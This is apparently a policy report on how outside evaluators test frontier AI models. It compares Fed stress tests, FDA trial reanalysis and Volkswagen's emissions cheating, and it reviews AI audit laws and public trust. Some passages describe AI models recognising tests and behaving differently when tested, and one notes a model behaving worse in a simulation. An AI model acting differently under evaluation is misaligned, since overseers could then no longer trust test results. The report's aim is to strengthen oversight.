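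For years the Fed described its models only in outline. The argument for secrecy is that banks could otherwise adapt to the models instead of becoming safer. Suppose the Fed's model predicts that one kind of loan would lose 4% in a recession and another 7%, although both would really lose 5.5%. A bank that knew this could move $50 billion from the second kind to the first. Its predicted losses would fall by $1.5 billion but its real losses would not change, so it might be allowed to hold less capital against the same risk. If many banks did this, they would all end up with too many of the assets whose risk the model underestimates.

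Banks argue that the secrecy is unfair because they can't challenge a model they haven't seen. According to Hintze (2026), the Fed's change of policy followed a 2024 lawsuit alleging that the hidden models produced volatile results. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agrees with much of this and has criticised the programme's "limited transparency" and the lack of any meaningful way to appeal (American Banker, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*).

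On 24 October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its stress test models and invite comments on them. It would also consult the public each year on the scenarios, and on any important change to a model (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The board voted 6–1 to seek comments, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. In December, it released a comparison of the 2025 results under the old and proposed models (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As*, 2025).

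The Fed finalised the scenarios for the 2026 stress test on 4 February, after considering comments on a draft. It extended the deadline for comments on the models to 21 February. While it collected those comments, its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) referred back to the June 2025 methodology for the 2026 test. The banks therefore had a say in the 2026 scenarios before the larger question about the models was settled.

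Publishing the Fed's models should expose some errors, but banks have much more reason to report errors that exaggerate their losses than errors that understate them. Academics and rival banks might report the understatements. Publishing the scenarios probably gives away less than publishing the models, as long as the Fed measures each bank's portfolio on a date before the scenarios appear. A bank can prepare for the models because they stay roughly the same from year to year.

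An AI evaluator might avoid this dilemma by publishing its scoring rule and keeping the questions secret. The Fed can't do this because its models are the scoring rule, and once the models and the scenario are public, a bank can calculate its result in advance.

### Medicines: reanalysing the data on each patient

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plan, its analysis and the data on individual patients, including their treatments, measurements and any side effects. FDA statisticians can recalculate the company's main result and then analyse the same data in other ways. Inspectors also visit some of the trial's hospitals and clinics to compare the submitted data with the original records.

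Reanalysing a company's trial data can reveal a mistake in the calculation, patients whom the company left out for a poor reason, or a result that depends on one favourable choice of method. A trial of the painkiller celecoxib shows how much the choice of period can matter. In 2000 a medical journal published six-month results suggesting that the drug caused fewer ulcers and ulcer complications than two older painkillers. Repeating the six-month calculation would have confirmed the published figure. But the trial had continued for longer, and FDA reviewers, who had the full data, found no significant advantage in serious ulcer complications.

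Reanalyzing a trial's data can't recover what the trial never recorded. Suppose a trial gives 1,000 patients a new drug and 1,000 an old one, and 50 people in each group have a heart attack. The doctors know who is taking which drug, and they overlook ten of the heart attacks in the new drug's group. The data then show 40 heart attacks in that group and 50 in the other, and every correct reanalysis will make the new drug look safer than it is. A trial that was too short, or that excluded the elderly, also leaves gaps that reanalysis can't fill.

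This problem arose with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, ran a trial called RECORD to test whether the drug harmed the heart, and both doctors and patients knew who was taking it. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, read individual patient records and found possible heart problems that had not been counted. The FDA then required an outside group at Duke University to judge the events again. Duke's 2013 results broadly matched the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug.

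Marciniak's search was worthwhile even though the overall result did not change, because nobody could have known that without the second review. But Duke could reclassify only events that had some record, and it could not make the trial blind after the patients had finished it.

The best time to correct a design is before the trial begins. Companies can ask the FDA to agree to the design of certain trials in advance, through a procedure called special protocol assessment. Kalkar and colleagues propose an evaluation plan for AI with a similar purpose. A new AI test usually takes weeks rather than years, so an evaluator who finds a bad design can often replace it instead of trying to rescue the data.

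### Car emissions: the test that Volkswagen's software recognised

American carmakers do most of the testing of their own cars. To get permission to sell a model, they run standard laboratory tests on it and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They must also disclose any device or software that changes how the pollution controls work in different conditions. The EPA repeats the tests on some cars in its own laboratory. After the cars go on sale, manufacturers test some that belong to private owners, and the EPA tests only a few dozen more a year, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015).

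In the laboratory, the car stands still while its wheels turn rollers. The main test lasts 1,874 seconds, and the driver must follow a fixed pattern of speeds published in the regulations. The fixed pattern makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015) reports that Volkswagen's software checked the car's speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and other signs. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when these matched a test and reduced them in normal driving.

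Repeating the official test could not reveal Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the software detected the test whether the EPA or Volkswagen ran it. The cars passed from the 2009 model year onwards.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, had hired them to measure diesel cars' emissions in normal driving, not to look for fraud. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, recalls that the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions by testing cars sold under the stricter American rules. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

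Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five routes in California, which included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They checked beforehand that none of the cars showed a fault. Two of the cars also took the official test in a California government laboratory. The report does not name the cars, but Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) and CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* identify them. The results for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, were:

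| Car | Official laboratory test | Road routes |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| 2013 Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | not tested | at or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre as it had in the laboratory. Its road emissions should have been lower, because the road tests began with warm engines, while the official test includes a cold start, and cold engines usually pollute more. The Passat averaged six times the limit over a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, though it met the limit on some flat stretches at a steady speed.

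The researchers repeated the official test and added one of their own on the same cars. The laboratory results ruled out the simplest explanation, that these particular Volkswagens were defective. The BMW showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in most real driving. Because they had tested only three cars, Thompson and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about diesel cars in general. The ICCT (2014) later combined their measurements with data from Europe, for a total of 15 cars and 97 trips.

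The measurements showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and recalled cars to fix it, but emissions improved little. In September 2015, almost 16 months after the researchers submitted their report, it admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. By then, the EPA and California were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States had the cheating software, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit.

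The EPA already owned portable equipment and used it on heavy lorries. An official told reporters that this was "where the emissions are", since diesel cars produced far less than 1% of all vehicle emissions of these pollutants. This focus is a sensible way to reduce pollution when manufacturers are honest. But it directed independent tests away from diesel cars, for which the limit was hard to meet and a manufacturer had more to gain by cheating.

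A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) told carmakers that it might now test any car under conditions expected in normal use. According to *EPA to Test Other Diesels*, it would not tell them what the extra tests were. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) found that the EPA had since used these tests to catch other manufacturers. In January 2017, for example, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of having an illegal device in some of its diesel vehicles. The Office also noticed that the division responsible had no written procedure for the new tests, and feared that it might drop them when money was short. It recommended that the EPA tell manufacturers in general terms what to expect but keep the methods secret.

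### What these methods depend on, and where AI differs

Checking a company's work succeeds only if the company hands over honest and fairly complete records. Auditors, the NRC and the FDA can all demand records, and can refuse approval or a clean report without them. Volkswagen defeated the EPA's checks partly by leaving its software out of the required disclosure. The road tests did not depend on that disclosure, because the researchers could get the cars and drive them without Volkswagen's help. AI evaluators can rarely test a closed model without the developer's help before its release.

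Independent testing depends more on having a trustworthy reference. Thompson and colleagues compared their portable equipment with laboratory instruments, and both measured grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. When a car then emitted 15 times the limit on the road, the unit of measurement could not reasonably explain the result. The NRC can compare its programs with experiments. The Fed has less to compare its models with, because severe recessions are rare and no two are alike. Its models are also the most disputed.

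AI evaluators are in a position closer to the Fed's than to the emissions researchers'. They have no settled way to measure a model's ability, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate, so they can't interpret a large gap between two tests the way the emissions researchers did.

AI models also change much faster than reactors or cars. The ICCT first approached the West Virginia team in November 2012, and Volkswagen confessed nearly three years later. The finding was still useful because hundreds of thousands of the cars were on the road. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as its flagship within months, so an investigation that long would end when few people still used the model. The NRC can save effort by relying on its approval of a similar design. Doing the same for AI is riskier because a new model can behave worse than the last, as GPT-6 Astra did in the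 UK institute's simulation.

Volkswagen's software resembles an AI model that recognises tests, but unfamiliar tests may not expose the model as reliably. Engineers wrote the software to look for one known test and let the cars pollute whenever it did not find it, so almost any unfamiliar test would have exposed it. An AI model can recognise tests without anyone programming it to do so, so a new and secret test could still miss the problem if it looks artificial.

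Evidence collected during ordinary use is harder to defeat in this way. The EPA's inspectors later found that roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study. The cars' software could not detect the sensors. But nobody had examined the readings for this purpose, and the EPA used such data only occasionally because there was so much of it and its quality was uncertain. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the developer's own records of everyday use.

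## What do AI laws and standards require of an evaluator's methods?

An outside evaluator's conclusion can depend on what the law requires it to check. The developer in the opening example scored 48% on its own test and had promised stronger safeguards at 50%. If the law required the evaluator to check the developer against its own safety framework, which sets the 50% threshold, the evaluator would report that the developer kept its promise. If the law required an external standard, and a regulator had set the limit at 45%, the developer would fail. If the law required the evaluator to form its own view of the risk, the evaluator might test the model, get 60%, and conclude that the developer had underestimated the risk.

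### Illinois: annual audits against the developer's own framework

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement in the law, SB 315, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Each must also hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

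The section requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether the developer did. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties to assess risks, and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer sets the thresholds, so the one in the example could have passed the audit just as easily with a threshold of 90% instead of 50%.

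The auditor's report must explain the audit's methodology, state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Skadden likewise reads the audit as covering compliance and internal controls. The statute contains nothing about the auditor testing a model.

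An auditor could still argue that some testing belongs in the audit. The same section bans any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", and re-running a test is one way to check whether a published result is true. However, the ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith, so an auditor might look only at how carefully the developer tested. A separate provision lets developers follow an equivalent federal law instead, if that law requires audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests that legislators wanted auditors to look at more than procedures, but the provision does not define the auditor's duties.

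An auditor may go beyond the framework, because the statute lists what the report must include and does not forbid anything else. The auditor's right of access is narrower, covering only materials "reasonably necessary" for the auditor's legal duties, and the listed materials do not include models. An auditor who thought a 90% threshold reckless could say so in the report but would probably need the developer's permission to test the model and prove it. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Although the payment can't depend on the result, a developer may well prefer a firm that does the minimum.

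The statute also requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The first part of that phrase is American accountants' name for their rules on auditing company accounts, but nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter from trade associations that calls the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and short of standards. The associations were opposing a bill on AI auditors, so they had a reason to stress this. But Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, also found no accepted criteria detailed enough to use.

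### How demanding are the frameworks?

An audit against a developer's framework can only be as strict as the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

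The scores are low partly because the companies were compared with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. For an auditor, vague wording is a more immediate problem. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. If a developer promises only to consider a pause, an auditor can verify only that it did so. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could keep their promises even if standards fell across the industry.

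One of SaferAI's criteria is whether third parties replicate the developer's evaluations. If a developer promised in its framework to allow this, Illinois law would require the auditor to check that promise. The auditor would only need to confirm that somebody had re-run the tests, not re-run them itself. But the law also gives developers a reason not to make the promise, because they could break any specific commitment they make. Public ratings that reward such commitments encourage developers to make them, though probably less strongly than legal penalties discourage it. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation.

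Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. An auditor checking compliance with these companies' frameworks would therefore rarely have to ask whether the developer had searched for hidden failures. The ratings measure what companies promised in writing, not the quality of the promised measures or whether anyone carries them out. A developer that invited outsiders to repeat its tests without having promised to would get no credit.

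### California: from an approved plan to a list of methods

California's SB 813 was originally much more ambitious. Under the March 2025 version, private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations would have certified AI models and applications. Developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. An organisation would have had to submit a plan to the state's attorney general to become a certifier.

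The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) lists what the plan had to cover. The applicant had to explain how it would audit models to verify that developers had taken "heightened care" and followed best practices before and after release. It also had to explain:

- how it would deal with specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that act on their own;
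- how long a certificate would last, and what changes to a model would require a new one;
- whether it would use outside security firms to evaluate models, and how it would train them.

Each organisation would have had a single plan for all of its work, whereas Kalkar and colleagues propose a new evaluation plan for each assessment. The attorney general would have judged "the viability and rigor of the applicant's evaluation methods", its plan for developing measurable standards, and its independence from the AI industry. If technology later made the methods obsolete, the attorney general could have withdrawn the designation.

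Evaluators would have applied an external standard, but each certifier would have written its own. Because certification would have protected developers from lawsuits, they would have had good reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The test of independence was also weak. The committee noted that the bill set no threshold for independence and let each applicant audit its own board and funding. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

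Legislators then rewrote the bill several times, first reducing the defence against lawsuits to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and later removing it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the January 2026 version, which created a state commission on AI standards and introduced the name "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An IVO still had to carry out the plan in its application.

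By June 2026 that plan had been dropped, and the commission was to write the standards instead. One standard would have set the minimum needed to comply with state law, and IVOs would have applied a second, more advanced one. This version would have given evaluators a public external standard. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field.

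The version that became law on 9 September has neither the commission nor its two standards. The Government Operations Agency must publish requirements for IVOs by 1 January 2028. Applicants must state the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has expert staff and manages conflicts of interest.

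The rigour of an applicant's methods is no longer a separate criterion. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, says the law will ensure that IVOs "use credible methodologies". The agency could require this, because the criteria in the law are only a minimum. The law itself requires applicants to document their methods, but an applicant could thoroughly document a poor method.

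The 2025 bill required independence from the AI industry, while the law focuses on independence from the developer under assessment, which is a lower requirement but easier to check. An IVO may accept payment from that developer at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result and the developer doesn't control the conclusions.

Under the final law, an IVO comes fairly close to forming its own view of risk. It chooses how to measure risk and does not have to use the developer's framework or any particular standard. However, developers do not have to hire an IVO, so a developer can read the published methods and choose the one whose tests it expects to pass. If somebody later sues, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court can still consider how good the tests were.

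### What California's register of auditors adds

Under a companion law, AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". An evaluator who only measures what a model can do probably falls outside this definition, unless another law makes that measurement part of compliance.

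Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Until someone writes such standards for frontier AI, this exception could apply to most of their work.

Legislators also reduced what auditors must disclose about their methods. An earlier text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, required auditors to describe their protocols "in sufficient detail to enable a third party to assess" whether their audits met industry standards, and to provide documents supporting any claim that the protocols were accurate or reliable. The final text requires them to name the standards they apply and describe the basis for such claims. The detailed description might have let another team judge the method or even repeat it, and a list of standards is much less useful for that.

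The final law requires auditors to report the limits of their work, including any material gaps in evidence or access. An auditor with four days and no access to a model's written reasoning would have to disclose both limits to the developer in the report. This disclosure is close to the "insufficient evidence" result that Kalkar and colleagues want.

AB 1405 also bars auditors from assessing their own work. A biosecurity specialist who helped a developer design a test could not later audit that test. The rule is sensible, but it could cause problems because the field has so few capable organisations, and those that help developers build better tests may have to give up auditing those tests.

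Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. A 2025 draft of SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, would have required annual audits of each large developer's compliance with its own safety protocol. Legislators removed that requirement, but Illinois has since adopted a very similar one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the new California laws are a first step towards audit requirements. She expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

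### The European Union: outside tests, with two exceptions

The European Union comes closer to requiring outsiders to test the model itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The Act does not require outside evaluators, but the voluntary Code of Practice obliges developers who sign it to use them. Stelling and colleagues describe the Code as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act.

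A developer that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for serious risks, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

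The exception for similar models resembles the American nuclear regulator's practice of relying on its approval of a similar design. It suits a smaller version of a tested model better than a new flagship, because the developer must have no reason to expect that the new model's differences from the tested one would increase the risk. The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one may matter more in practice, because few organisations can do this work, and a developer that offers little time or poor access will find even fewer.

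The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* notes that model evaluations under the Code must also demonstrate internal validity (the result comes from the model, not from a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone who repeats the test can get the same result). Records good enough to prove reproducibility would also help an outsider replicate the developer's tests. The Code requires developers to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so it covers part of what the frameworks in SaferAI's study mostly left out.

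The Code does not specify whether outside evaluators should repeat the developer's tests or design their own. But it prohibits developers from storing and analysing the evaluators' prompts, or the model's answers, without permission. There would be little point in this protection if evaluators only asked the developer's own questions, so the drafters probably expected at least some private tests.

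Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can do so when the documents a developer supplies are not enough to show whether the developer complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk to the EU, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

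When the European Commission investigates a risk, it can choose its own methods and form its own view, even if the developer has never made a claim about that risk. This power mainly applies to models already on the European market, so it does not replace testing before release.

### Proposals and promises in Washington

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers would hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) twice a year. The IVO would verify compliance and assess whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

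The word "adequate" makes this broader than the Illinois audit, because an auditor who thought a 90% threshold reckless would have to report it. The IVO would see unredacted documents and interview staff, while a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models itself. This resembles Shlegeris's division between people who generate facts and people who analyse them. The Center would also write the IVOs' standards of practice, and those standards would probably determine how strictly the IVOs judged adequacy.

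Anthropic published its own proposal the same month. Developers would have to give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and to their unredacted risk report. The evaluator would provide "their own assessment" of a list of risks and publish a review of the report, including any disagreement with its main claims. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

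Of these American texts, Anthropic's proposal most clearly requires an evaluator to form its own view, although the law would set the list of dangers. Anthropic also has an interest in the proposal. METR already reviews Anthropic's risk reports in much this way, so the rule would burden Anthropic less than a competitor without such an arrangement.

The promise in the September 2026 White House document to work with an outside auditor or evaluator is much vaguer. It would cover both an accounting firm that checked whether a developer followed its framework and a team that spent months trying to break the model's safeguards.

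### A guide to running tests that already exist

The international network's guide, published in July 2026, gives much more detailed advice on method than any of these laws, but it is only for outside evaluators who run automated tests that somebody else has written. It does not cover designing new tests, red teaming, long agent tasks, studies of how much a model helps people, or interpreting the results. The network chose this subject because it expects new evaluators to start with existing automated tests.

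The guide tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to inspect individual questions by hand where possible. It also tells them to divide the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, roughly 70–80% to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Keeping the last set separate is meant to stop evaluators from tuning their method to the questions used for the final score.

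Keeping some tasks for the end protects the final score from overfitting but makes it noisier. If an evaluator had 100 tasks and kept 25 for the end, the final score of a model that solves about half of them would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A gap between 48% and 60% would then be very weak evidence of a real difference. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and considers the absolute number of questions more important.

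The guide also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any substantial discrepancy, because a company that hosts a model may run a compressed or wrongly configured version. The evaluator would then underrate the model without knowing why. The check is weak because it uses only the small exploratory set. A model that solves 48% of tasks will fail all five tasks in a set about 4% of the time, so the check would reveal only a severe fault.

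Looking for mistakes only when two results differ is also risky. An evaluator who gets 60% when the developer reported 48% may search for a fault, find something plausible and change it. An evaluator who gets 48% will probably not look for one, even if both scores are wrong for the same reason. Over many tests, this habit would pull outside results towards the developer's. Evaluators can avoid it by applying the same checks whether or not the scores match.

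### Where each text falls on the four-step scale

The steps are (1) reviewing the developer's evidence, (2) re-running its tests, (3) testing its claims with new methods and (4) choosing one's own question.

| Text | Is the evaluation compulsory? | What the evaluator works from | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | yes, every year from 2028 | the statute and the developer's own framework | 1, perhaps 2 if a published result is in doubt |
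| California SB 813 | no | methods the IVO has documented | any, as the IVO and the developer agree |
| California AB 1405 | no, but auditors must register | state law, and industry standards where they exist | 1 |
| EU Code of Practice | for companies that sign, with two exceptions | a set of serious risks | 2 or 3 |
| Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | when the Commission decides | the Act, or the Commission's own view of a risk | up to 4 |
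| Great American AI Act (draft) | would be, twice a year | the Act, and whether the framework is adequate | 1 for IVOs, higher for the federal Center |
| Anthropic's proposal | would be | the evaluator's own view of listed risks | 1 and 3 |
| White House document | promised by the companies that signed | left open by the promise | any |
| International network's guide | no | existing tests | 2, or 3 if the developer did not use the same tests |
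| SaferAI's replication criterion | no | the developer's tests | 2 |

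## How does the choice of method affect public trust in the results?

Suppose the outside team in the opening example publishes its result. It might report 48%, the same as the developer, if it repeated the developer's test, or 60% if it wrote its own. Most people who hear about the result will never see the tasks, and few could judge them anyway, so whether they believe it will depend mainly on whether they trust the team.

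An evaluation team is trustworthy if it is honest and competent, but public trust depends on whether people believe it is. Car buyers trusted the official emissions results of Volkswagen's diesels for years, although those results were useless as a guide to the cars' emissions on the road. People can also distrust a careful evaluator because they dislike its associates. A method that makes people trust evaluations more without making the evaluations more trustworthy could therefore do harm, since people would trust the bad ones more too.

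### Trusting the evidence or trusting the evaluator

Readers can accept a conclusion because they can inspect the evidence, or because the evaluator seems to have good judgement. Buck Shlegeris distinguishes these cases by asking whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. If an evaluator writes only "based on private facts, things look ok", readers have no evidence to examine. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism and expects to change the name. Stating a fact that readers can't verify is not evidence-laundering, because they only have to believe that the evaluator isn't lying about it.

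When readers have only the evaluator's word, suspecting that it would call any model safe makes a favourable report less convincing but doesn't weaken an unfavourable one. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that an honest evaluator would call 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones safe. A favourable report from an honest evaluator then raises the chance that the model is safe to 83%. If the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator would have said "safe" whatever it found, the same report raises it only to 62%. An unfavourable report makes it 94% likely that the model is dangerous, with or without this suspicion, because an evaluator that always says "safe" would never have written it.

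Readers who suspect the opposite, that evaluators exaggerate danger, would discount the unfavourable report instead. Publishing the evidence helps with both suspicions, even if most people can't follow it, because experts they trust more can check it for them.

### What surveys have measured

Americans seem to want outside checks on AI. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, nine out of ten respondents supported guardrails for AI systems, and 86% favoured making developers meet "independent safety standards", even if that slowed AI development.

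In a 2025 survey by Fathom, 67% of respondents had a positive impression of independent verification organizations (IVOs), and 70% thought IVOs were "an important first step" for AI safety. 56% would entrust "independent subject matter experts" with developing the guardrails. Fathom campaigns for IVOs, so it had an interest in a favourable answer.

Kalkar and colleagues quote only a few words of each question and don't give the sample sizes. The wording probably matters more than the sample size. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error on Fathom's 67% would be about three points. But few people know what an IVO is, so their first impression is likely to depend on how the interviewer describes it.

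These figures measure support for outside checks in general, not reactions to a particular method. Respondents who favoured IVOs may have imagined different things, such as inspectors attacking a model or an accountant reading a company's files. The Quinnipiac question was about standards, so a person could agree with it without having a view on who should do the testing.

Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents to another survey, by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, saw a role for IVOs mainly where the possible harm is "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight is too weak. Respondents rated a combination of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. This gives some support to using more than one kind of check, although combining IVOs with other forms of oversight differs from having one evaluator use two methods.

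To measure how the choice of method affects trust, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read reports that differ only in how the evaluator tested the model. If half of those who read about a repeat of the developer's test trusted the result, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They would also have to vary the quality of the evaluation. If the sentence "we wrote our own tests" raised the share of readers who trust an evaluation by ten percentage points whether it was careful or careless, it would not help readers tell the two apart.

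### A matching score can look like an endorsement

When an outside team gets the developer's score on the developer's test, it confirms only that the developer ran the test properly, but the press is likely to report that independent experts have confirmed the model is safe. If a third of the tasks later turn out to be broken, people may reasonably blame the team as well as the developer, even if nobody asked the team to check the tasks.

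Kalkar and colleagues propose that a finding should apply only to one version of a system in a stated use, not to a developer, a family of models or a brand. The record would also list what the evaluator did not examine. This would protect a careful reader, but it would do little for someone who sees only the developer's announcement. An evaluator could make the result harder to quote misleadingly by putting the limit in the same sentence, for example by writing that it reproduced the score but did not check whether the test measures the danger.

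A test designed by the evaluator looks more independent than a repeat of the developer's test because the evaluator visibly made the choices. However, the developer can then say that the tasks were too easy or the harness was unrealistic. Experts may be able to settle the dispute by exchanging tasks and harnesses, but members of the public who hear two organisations accuse each other of bad testing have little basis for judging who is right and may believe the one they already liked.

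Different tests also make it hard to compare companies. Shlegeris thinks comparable results are useful for pressing AI companies to behave better. But a company that expects to appear in a ranking has more to lose by sharing private information, so an evaluator that compares companies can lose some of its access. He notes that METR deliberately made its Frontier Risk Report very hard to use for comparing companies.

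An evaluator that gets too little access has to decide how to score what it couldn't see. If it gives its best guess, a company with something embarrassing to hide is better off hiding it. If it gives a bad mark, the company can say that the evaluator doesn't know the facts. Shlegeris describes how AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a poor rating for security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then said they found the ratings less credible. A member of the public might have trusted the ratings more because they penalized companies for disclosing little. Reporting "No rating, because the company refused access" would be more accurate than a guess or a bad mark, but it would put less pressure on the company.

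### Tests that the public can't see

Developers could train on test tasks if they were public, but keeping them private also stops the public from checking whether they are any good. Shlegeris distinguishes reports that omit the company's secrets from those that omit the evaluator's own, and he puts the dangerous-capability tests of METR and the UK AI Security Institute in the second group. Readers likewise had to trust that the private tests in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro were fair.

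EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A test can be repeatable without being public, because a second evaluator can run it under a confidentiality agreement. Readers would then need only to trust that at least one of the two organisations is honest and competent, which is easier than trusting a particular one.

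An evaluator could also publish a random sample of its tasks. If it released 20 out of 200 and outside experts found no faults, readers could be 95% confident that no more than about 26 of the 200 were broken. This would rule out a test as faulty as SWE-bench Pro, although 26 broken tasks could still move a score by several points. Someone else should choose the sample so that the evaluator couldn't release only its best work, and the evaluator would have to replace the 20 tasks afterwards.

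The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks before testing. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. When the evaluator retires the test and releases the tasks, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the evaluator didn't change the tasks after seeing the results. However, this check is only possible long after the developer has released the model.

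### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

An evaluator that runs its own tasks on a publicly available model can publish as much of its evidence as it likes, but one that works from a developer's internal data usually needs the developer's permission. METR relied on such data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

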